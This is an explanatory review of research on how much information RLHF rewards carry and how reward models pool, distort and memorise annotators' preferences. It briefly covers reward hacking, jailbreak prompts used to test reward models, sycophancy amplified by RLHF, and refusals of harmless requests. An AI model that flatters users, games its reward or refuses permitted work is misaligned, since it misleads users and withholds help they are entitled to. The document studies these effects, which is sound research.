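The direction is the change in parameters that would make the sampled answer more likely. It depends on the policy and the answer, but not on the reward function. The advantage is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than expected, so any information in the update about the reward function must come through that number. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, the data processing inequality limits that information to log₂ B bits per episode, however large the model is.

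A reward that marks a maths answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each, so the rewards could provide at most about 320,000 bits over the whole run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, matched full training even at its smallest setting of about 3 million parameters.

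A reward model's score can take more values than just right or wrong. If 256 levels were distinguishable, each episode could carry up to 8 bits. The policy can learn less than this maximum, and Thinking Machines notes that a policy that never earns any reward learns nothing. Other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each episode.

Other researchers questioned how general the claim is, and *sft v rl* (2025), a personal blog post, collects several of their replies. Susan Zhang argued that the limit comes from giving a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps could carry more information. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a rare success should change the model more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success does carry about 20 bits, but each failure carries almost nothing, so the average is far below one bit per attempt.

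*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, also a personal blog post, describes a small direct test of this claim. Models had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. In theory, supervised learning should need about the same number of episodes whatever N is, while reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward should need a number proportional to N. The author reports that the results on this task matched the theory across 60 training runs.

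*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful update can be. The researchers trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 per cent. They explain that rewards carry few bits but those bits are relevant, whereas supervised training also pushes a model to store irrelevant details of the example answers.

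Part of the gain may have come from how the model presented its answers, since the same model started at 88 per cent in another of the researchers' set-ups. They also suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment rewarded exact matches with the right answer rather than using human preferences, and the GSM8K runs had no KL penalty.

The result still matters for annotators' traits. Training could store at most 208 bits in thirteen 16-bit parameters, and that was enough to bring out a skill the model may already have largely had. Selecting a value or habit that a model can already express might take just as little information. The same 208 bits could also encode 39 separate choices of one annotator from a group of 40.

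Bit counts for supervised training can also be misleading. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies training in which a teacher model guides a student model at every token of the student's own answers. Different tokens can lead to almost the same update, so counting them can greatly overstate how much there is to learn.

### Reward models with a built-in bottleneck

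Some researchers deliberately limit the information a reward model can pass on. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model that discards information about answers unless it helps predict which one people preferred. The design is meant to stop policies from exploiting accidental features of the training data, such as length.

InfoRM first converts each answer into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and then computes the score from that list. Writing X for the text of the two answers, S for the lists of numbers and Y for the label, its training aims to maximise

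I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards information that predicts the label, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. (This β is separate from the one in the KL penalty.) In practice, training penalizes the average KL divergence between the model's noisy numbers and a fixed bell-shaped distribution. This limits the information the numbers can carry, for the same reason that the KL divergence from the reference model limits what an answer reveals.

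Miao and colleagues trained policies against InfoRM and against a standard reward model, using Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and PPO. When GPT-4 judged the answers to helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5 per cent of the time, lost 12 per cent and tied the rest. The InfoRM policies also wrote shorter answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

"Irrelevant" here means not predictive enough of the pooled labels, and a personal taste can be predictive. Suppose one annotator always picks the answer with bullet points, while everyone else is indifferent to them. If this person supplies a fifth of the labels, bullet points win 60 per cent of the time, and knowing which answer has them gives 0.03 bit about the label. With β at 0.1, the setting that worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests, the penalty for storing that feature would exceed the gain. If the person supplies half the labels,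 bullet points win 75 per cent of the time and the feature gives 0.19 bit, which is more than the penalty. By this simplified calculation, InfoRM would drop the tastes of annotators who supply a small share of the labels and keep those of annotators who supply a large share.

The experiments don't settle whether this happens. To imitate disagreement between annotators, Miao and colleagues had a larger model label the pairs and then deliberately mislabelled a quarter of them. InfoRM performed well despite these errors, while the standard reward model became unstable. But unlike random errors, a real annotator's taste is consistent, so a model can learn it.

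A later version, Miao, Ding and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), adds a penalty during reinforcement learning for answers whose lists of numbers lie far from those of the starting model's answers. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking while restricting the policy less than a KL penalty would. A developer who used it in place of the KL penalty would no longer directly restrict the KL divergence from the reference model, which would also loosen the limit on how much each answer can reveal about the reward model.

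## What happens to disagreement when everyone's labels train one reward model?

Pooling labels cancels out differences between annotators only where those differences are equal and opposite. If more annotators lean one way than the other, or if one has a strong preference and the others have no preference, the reward model learns that preference as if everyone shared it.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers to a prompt. Sixty per cent slightly prefer answer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B. Their labels record only the choice, so in the training data A simply wins 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in scores that fits this best is

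score of A − score of B = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy favours A by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so a user would get B less than 2 per cent of the time.

The labels don't record how strongly the minority felt, so they would look the same if the 60 per cent had felt strongly and the 40 per cent hardly cared. The reward model still reflects the minority's size, because a reward gap of 0.41 indicates a close vote. Policy training then almost erases that information. With β at 1, the ideal policy would give A 60 per cent of the time, matching the vote. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it would favour A by more than 600 million to 1, although real training stops well short of that ideal.

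A gap of 0.41 doesn't show that the pool is divided, either. The gap would be the same if every annotator were unsure and picked A six times out of ten. It would also be the same with the bullet-point lover described earlier, who supplies a fifth of the labels while everyone else is indifferent, because indifferent annotators have no opposing preference to cancel that one.

An annotator who supplies only one label in 40 has much less effect. If everyone else is indifferent, that person's favourite wins 51.25 per cent of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.05 and odds of about 1.6 to 1 in the ideal policy. A preference that small would exceed two standard errors only after about 6,400 relevant comparisons, so a real reward model might not learn it.

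### Why pooled labels rank answers by Borda count

Most prompts have far more than two possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. They prove that Bradley–Terry training averages over hidden context according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

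Borda count of A = average, over all answers X, of P(a random annotator prefers A to X)

The proof assumes a finite set of answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

Once training has minimised the loss, no small change to an answer's score can reduce it further. This means that each answer's predicted wins, added up over all opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so if answer A had more actual wins than answer B, A must also have the higher score. A small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists, doesn't change this conclusion.

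Borda count can favour a different answer from majority rule, as one of the paper's examples shows. Sixty per cent of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. If an answer's chance of beating itself counts as one half, the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although A would win a majority vote against either rival and has the highest average value.

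If C were not in the set, A would come first. So whose preferences win can depend on which other answers the annotators compared. The theorem describes a real reward model only roughly, because developers mostly collect comparisons of answers their current models tend to write, rather than pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover average values from such labels. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half the pool values B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. If the two halves valued B at 1 and −3 instead, B would be worse on average, but the labels would split evenly between A and B in both cases.

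They illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on pooled feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a great deal. But ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard, since a system that gave extreme preferences their full weight could end up serving a small group of extremists.

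Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants answer A to rank first can help it by always voting against A's strongest rival, even when they think the other answer is worse.

Pooling pairwise labels can also hide what types of annotator gave them. If one annotator ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair of answers splits one to one. Two annotators with different tastes, who rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, produce the same splits. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. OpenAI's contractors did rank four or more answers at a time, but the training loss breaks each ranking into pairs. Developers who record who gave each label have other options,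 including reward models for individuals.

### When the prompt reveals who is choosing

A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so for a given prompt it learns the average preference of the people likely to have labelled similar prompts. If the wording, topic or opinions in a prompt correlate with who the annotator was, a single reward model can learn different preferences for different people without being given their names.

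This effect can be strong. Suppose A and B in the 60/40 example are two styles of answer, and annotators write their own prompts. A certain dialect word appears in 30 per cent of the minority's prompts and 2 per cent of the majority's, so a prompt containing it is ten times as likely to come from the minority as from the majority (0.4 × 0.30 against 0.6 × 0.02). The reward model should therefore follow the minority's preference on prompts with that word, scoring B higher by log 10 = 2.3, and the majority's preference on all the others, scoring A higher by about 0.74.

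Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this effect in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where annotators had labelled one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They wanted to study what happens when a reward model has no information about which goal a label served. But the prompts usually indicated the goal, because those in the harmlessness part were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour and those in the helpfulness part mostly were not. Reward models trained on both parts scored responses to each kind of prompt by the appropriate goal.

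To remove the clue, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for one trained on the mixture. Some of the labels were artificial, and the team did not train a policy.

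A prompt can reveal the annotator's tastes only if it is related to the annotator. Anthropic's annotators typed the conversations they judged, so their prompts contained many clues about them. When OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to customers' prompts, a customer's dialect carried no information about the contractor, unless certain contractors tended to receive certain kinds of prompt. The policy also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn to give users who write like a minority of annotators the answers that minority preferred, whether or not those users want them.

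Opinions stated in a prompt work in a similar way. Two annotators with opposite politics might each state a view in the prompt and then pick the answer that agrees with it. Their political preferences would cancel if the prompts contained no views. Because the prompts do contain them, both sets of labels fit one rule, which is to agree with the user.

Such a preference among annotators doesn't always make agreeing answers score higher on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this by constructing a case in which most agreeing answers score well but a few score extremely badly. If 19 in 20 agreeing answers scored 3 points above the alternatives and the twentieth scored 80 points below, agreeing answers would win about 90 per cent of comparisons but still have a lower average score. The average matters most while the policy is close to the reference model. A policy trained hard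 against these scores would avoid the rare bad answers and keep the other agreeing ones.

### Disputed pairs in real data

Disagreement is common in preference data, and much of it is about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained individual annotators' labels for two datasets previously available only with pooled labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

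They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 per cent of the disputes in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous prompts each contributed to between 20 and 32 per cent, and errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on pooled 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart where annotators had strongly preferred different answers.

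This happens partly because developers often reduce several labels to the majority's choice before training. In the example above, this would turn a 60/40 split into 100/0, removing the minority's choice before the reward model was trained. But the researchers also trained models on every individual label, which in theory should narrow the score gap for disputed pairs, and those models were no better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. When the researchers used a small score gap as a sign of dispute, the standard models did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

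This is consistent with the Borda theorem, which assumes unlimited labels for every pair. A real reward model has only a few labels for each pair it trains on and none for new pairs, so it has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. One of the all-label models gave agreed pairs 67 per cent confidence. If a reward model gave a disputed pair the same confidence, the odds in the ideal policy would rise from 58:1 to about 1,200:1.

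Replacing the reward model with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 74 per cent of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent.

Reward models that predict a range of scores do somewhat better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer an average score and a spread. An improved version by Zhang and colleagues reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the chance of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

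Disagreement is hard to model partly because a 60 per cent preference fits a score gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels to determine both the gap and the spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) drops the assumption that opinions have a single peak. Its model predicts a distribution of scores, which has several peaks more often on the HelpSteer2 examples where annotators disagreed more. The paper also finds that human ratings often fall into separate clusters instead of scattering around a mean.

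Information about the spread helps only if the developer uses it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, one of these models ranked the harmful answer higher 32 per cent of the time when they compared average scores. When they compared pessimistic estimates, taken from the bottom 1 per cent of each answer's range, this fell to 13 per cent with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. If reinforcement learning uses only the average, the policy learns no more about disagreement than it would from an ordinary score.

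Differences between whole groups of annotators can also be invisible in summary figures. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts with crowd workers on part of MultiPref. The two groups' majorities picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six language models in the same order. Six models are too few to show that such differences always cancel. A reward model trains on the individual comparisons rather than on the ranking, so it could learn either group's preferences where the two differ consistently. Experiments that mix groups' opinions in known proportions test this more directly.

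### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some labels may not express a lasting preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback may not reflect genuine preferences. They looked for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once. One annotator rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

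The erratic ratings of "Hello" would average out. Under Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem on noise, random variation preserves the ranking of answers if it is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, though it narrows the gaps between them. If everyone prefers A but a fifth of the labels are coin tosses, A wins 90 per cent of comparisons instead of all of them. Sensitivity to wording is less likely to disappear, because the wording is also part of the reward model's input. If many annotators find technical language less alarming, the model can learn to score it as less alarming.

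Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people judged how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not remove that difference.

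According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations with five annotators at a time, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators took part. Another 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, bringing the total to 18.7 per cent. Similarly, the 13-point gap is between the two halves, so dropping one of them would move the overall average by only about half as much.

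The measure is also questionable. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so someone who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones within a theme would give widely varying ratings and could count as inconsistent, while someone who rated every self-harm prompt as dangerous would count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

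Lasting differences between people also appear in these ratings, but they are small. Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated annotators rated them as less harmful. Personal traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the analysis included interactions between traits.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) trained reward models and found that some of the arbitrariness in annotators' labels averages out. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data against 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, annotators still preferred the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on their labels did so about 22 per cent of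 the time. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate fell only from 14.4 per cent to between 13 and 14 per cent. The remaining disagreement could reflect a habit the annotators share, or GPT-4o's mistakes in applying the principles.

The reward models also ranked the principles in roughly the same order of priority as the annotators, but the policies trained against them did not. The Llama-based reward model ordered 14 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The policy trained against it ordered 71 per cent differently, about the same as before its training. But Buyl and colleagues tested the policies by asking them to choose between two answers, and those choices may not reflect what the policies would write themselves.

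### Moods that many annotators share

An annotator's state of mind may also affect labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no direct evidence of this in preference data and base their argument on the documented strain of related work, mainly content moderation.

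The effect of one person's bad afternoon would average out, because moods vary between people and over time, but a strain that shifts many people's labels in the same direction would not. Suppose such a strain affects a fifth of all labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives a score gap of 0.12. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would favour the comforting answer by about 3.3 to 1.

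Shared working conditions also make averaging less effective at cancelling out moods that have no overall direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and the labels within a team have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The 0.1 is hypothetical, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators. To check whether annotators favor comforting answers more as they read more distressing material, researchers would need records of who labelled what and when, which developers and their vendors rarely release.

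## What does a reward model memorise about the people who labelled its data?

Reward models memorise some of the individual choices in their training data, especially choices that other people's labels don't predict. There is much less evidence that they learn what a whole social group prefers. In the most direct study, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two public datasets of human preferences that record who made each choice.

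### Two datasets that record who chose

PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about the participant's values and some about a controversial subject, so that people would disagree.

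The second dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four answers written by the same Llama model and were told to follow only their own opinion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) designed the dataset because they thought the answers in earlier ones, including PRISM, were too similar to reveal some preferences. For example, if a grieving person asks for support and all four answers are secular, no annotator can show a preference for a religious one. The researchers therefore prompted the model to write answers that represented diverse values.

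The team tested the effect of more diverse answers using an AI judge and direct preference training, rather than human labels and a reward model. The judge always picked the answer with more traditional values, and the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on its choices. The judge found the trained model more traditional than the untrained one 56 per cent of the time when the answers were PRISM's original ones, and 81 per cent of the time when they were deliberately diverse, where 50 per cent would mean no change. How much labels reveal about people's values therefore depends partly on which answers those people could choose from.

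Verhoeven and colleagues used about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,396 PRISM users, or about 41 per user. They also used an English-language subset of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States, or about 180 per user.

### Measuring memorisation

A reward model may predict a choice correctly because it memorised that choice or because most people would have chosen the same way. Counterfactual memorisation separates these by comparing reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that did not:

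memorisation = P(annotator's choice), pair in training data − P(annotator's choice), pair held out

Each P is an average over several reward models. If the models that trained on a pair give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9 and the models that didn't give it 0.3, memorisation is 0.6. If the models that didn't train on the pair give it 0.85, memorisation is only 0.05, because other people's labels were enough to predict the choice.

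For each dataset, the team trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each training set left out some users, and every user's labels were in 20 of the sets and missing from five. Because all of a user's labels were left out together, a reward model could not predict a held-out choice from the same person's other labels.

It also means the measure combines two effects. A high value could mean that the reward model stored one particular choice or learned the person's habits from their other pairs.

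The amount of memorisation in this study may not be typical. Accuracy on held-out data was best after one pass through the training data, but the team trained for three passes to study memorisation beyond that point. Developers usually stop after one pass, which should result in less memorisation. But the team also used LoRA, which trained only about 2 per cent of the parameters, and earlier research suggests that such methods lead to less memorisation than full training.

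### Easy pairs, familiar styles and long answers

Most pairs showed little memorisation, because the reward models predicted the choice whether or not they had trained on the pair. To find out what distinguished the rest, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded how the answers in each pair differed, such as in length, politeness and whether one refused the request. They added the datasets' information about users and trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from all these features. The features explained 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33 per cent in Community Alignment. They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

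Much of what the reward models memorised came from easy pairs, in which a PRISM user had rated one answer far above the other. Training on such a pair made the models much more confident in the user's choice. On pairs they hadn't trained on, a wide gap in ratings made little difference to their confidence unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of memory, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

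Part of this result may come from how the team trained the models. For PRISM, the training formula included the gap between the user's two ratings, so it treated strong and weak preferences differently. The formula for Community Alignment did not include this gap, yet a similar pattern appeared. For that dataset, the team estimated the strength of a preference from how many other people had made the same choice.

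The pattern in Community Alignment may have a simpler explanation. When annotators split seven to three over the same pair, a reward model that isn't given their identities fits the labels best by matching the split, so it gives the dissenters' choice a probability of 0.3, even when their labels are in the training data. The model can more easily memorise a dissenter's choice on a prompt that nobody else labelled, and annotators in both datasets wrote many of their own prompts.

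The reward models also memorised features of how researchers built the datasets. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned the styles of the 21 language models and favoured those that users generally liked. When someone preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models tended to get the choice wrong unless they had trained on that choice.

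Simple cues had a similar effect. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on length, complexity and whether an answer did what the user asked, so they had to memorise many of the cases in which an annotator preferred a short answer or a refusal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found the same kind of weakness in other reward models and in AI judges, with an 89.5 per cent preference for structured answers and a 60.1 per cent preference for verbose ones. It linked such biases to the reward models' training data.

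A reward model therefore has little to memorise from an annotator with common tastes, and more from one who likes brief answers. In a separate analysis of PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the preferred answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was often brief, sometimes a single word. By contrast, the reward models were only moderately good at predicting choices in pairs about divisive political subjects, whether or not they had trained on those pairs.

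### The second wave of annotators

User traits helped to predict memorisation in Community Alignment but not much in PRISM. On the study's scale of importance, they scored 0.19 in Community Alignment, second to the strength of the preference at 0.47. In PRISM they scored 0.06, while the identity of the model that wrote the answer scored 0.45.

Most of the effect in Community Alignment came from people with no more than a secondary education. They were about 14 per cent of users and supplied about 22 per cent of the pairs. The reward models predicted these users' choices much less well when the users were held out of training. The models received no information about education, so they could only have picked up the trait from the prompts these people wrote and the answers they preferred, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that they did.

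But roughly nine in ten of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Verhoeven and colleagues say was meant to bring in more people with less education. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the first wave's labels in April and May 2025 and the second wave's in September and October. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between less-educated users and the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. Any other difference between the waves could still look like an effect of education, because the analysis did not include the wave as a separate feature.

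SHAP is also unreliable at separating traits that overlap this much. In the same analysis, living in India and living in the United States each appeared to reduce memorisation, even though every user in the subset lived in one or the other.

The way the team split the users also gives reason to doubt that the reward models learned what less-educated people prefer. Each run held out only about a fifth of users, so most less-educated users normally stayed in the training data. If this group had shared a distinctive taste that showed in their prompts, the models could have learned it from the users in the training data and predicted the choices of those held out. The models predicted those choices poorly, which suggests that they memorised individual people's choices instead.

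Inconsistent labelling could also produce this result. A reward model can't predict an almost random choice from other labels, but it can memorise it. Even after training on this group's choices, the reward models were worse than usual at predicting them, which is consistent with noisier labels or with a minority taste that the models had only partly fitted.

The result in PRISM may be weak because the dataset has fewer labels per person, or because its answers differed too little in the values they expressed. Another possible reason is that its prompts gave few clues about who had written them. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, religion and birthplace predicted what people talked about, and 11 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. But when they grouped prompts with very similar meanings, 84 per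 cent of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. One group of prompts, which asked whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

A reward model's scores can change when a prompt states a person's identity. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The same answer tended to score higher when the attribute was white or male. Raising the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but the model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which would reward a policy for treating the two groups differently. The experiment doesn't show whether this pattern came from annotators or from the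 base model.

### How far the reward-model study goes

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This model memorised slightly more pairs, but they were largely the same ones. The comparisons they present are for PRISM, so they don't test the finding about education, which comes from Community Alignment. Much larger models, or models from other families, might behave differently.

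Five held-out runs per pair also give only a rough estimate. If the probability the reward models assign to a choice typically varies by 0.2 between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.09. A memorisation value of 0.1 for a single pair would then mean little, although averages over thousands of pairs can still be informative.

Memorisation varied more among one user's pairs than between users, so the reward models didn't simply memorise some people and ignore others. The links between features and memorisation are correlations, because the team didn't change any feature to see whether memorisation changed too. They also didn't train a policy, so the study can't show whether a memorised choice would affect a chatbot's answers.

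### Is the annotator unusual, or are the examples hard?

A reward model may do badly on a new person's labels because that person has unusual habits or because their examples are difficult for any model. Leaving all of a person's labels out of the training data can't separate these explanations. Geva, Goldberg and Berant separated them in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) by putting some of a person's examples back into the training data and testing on the rest.

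They used BERT, an early language model, and three datasets that test language understanding. Annotators had written the questions or sentences in these datasets, so the models could learn a person's writing style as well as their judgements. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 examples, and one person wrote 24 per cent of them.

Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI, a much larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A smaller gain on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, could have been due to chance.

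BERT could often recognise prolific annotators from their text alone. For the five most prolific in CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, it scored below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data. For five groups of less prolific OpenBookQA annotators, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in only about half the cases.

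To test whether the examples were simply hard, they moved 10, 20 or 30 per cent of a prolific annotator's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five of the most prolific annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It should have changed little if the problem were difficulty, so the models had learned something about each person that carried over to that person's other examples. On MNLI the change was small, which suggests that difficulty mattered more there.

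Researchers could run this test without new annotators by training reward models on part of each Community Alignment user's preference labels and testing them on the rest. If accuracy rose on a person's held-out choices, the reward model would have learned a lasting habit of that person, but if it rose only on the training data, the model would have memorised individual choices.

### Individuals rather than groups

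Verhoeven and colleagues also couldn't test directly whether a model learns about a group or about the individuals in it. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this by controlling what information a model received about each annotator. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer used in reward models, to predict each person's rating.

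One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. On new texts labelled by annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to an ID number did not substantially improve them further.

For annotators who were not in the training data, adding ID numbers or demographic information gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. An unfamiliar ID number could not have helped, but demographic information should have if the model had learned how groups tend to rate texts.

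The earlier gain from demographic information came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, because the model was using demographic profiles to identify individuals. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared.

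This supports reading the Community Alignment result as memorisation of individual choices, though the evidence is indirect. Orlikowski and colleagues studied ratings of single texts by annotators in the United States, and cite an earlier study in which demographic information helped more than ID numbers. Groups may also differ more in which chatbot answers they prefer on some subjects than on others. On everyday prompts, at least, their preferences seem to be similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across countries.

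An ordinary reward model is not given annotators' ID numbers or demographic profiles. But a distinctive style in one person's prompts could identify them, as a dialect word can identify a group, and the reward model could then apply that person's preferences to anyone who writes similarly.

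## Does the policy repeat what the reward model memorised?

A policy rarely repeats text from its reward model's training data, although Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorise some of the choices in that data. The policy can still learn what those choices have in common, such as a preference for a certain kind of answer, and most memorisation tests don't measure this.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study to follow training examples through every stage of RLHF. It used models that fill in missing code for programmers.

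### Planted file paths

The team wanted examples that no model had seen, so they had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs that used a fictitious code library. Each example had a prompt, which was the code around a gap, and a target, which was the code that filled it.

In 2,992 of the programs, the target was a file path, the address of a file on someone's computer. The team replaced 1,489 of these with invented paths that looked like personal data, many containing a made-up person's name, and labelled those examples good. It used 100 invented paths, each in about 15 programs. The other 1,503 kept their original paths and were labelled bad. In the remaining 3,562 programs, the target was a random line of code and the label was always good.

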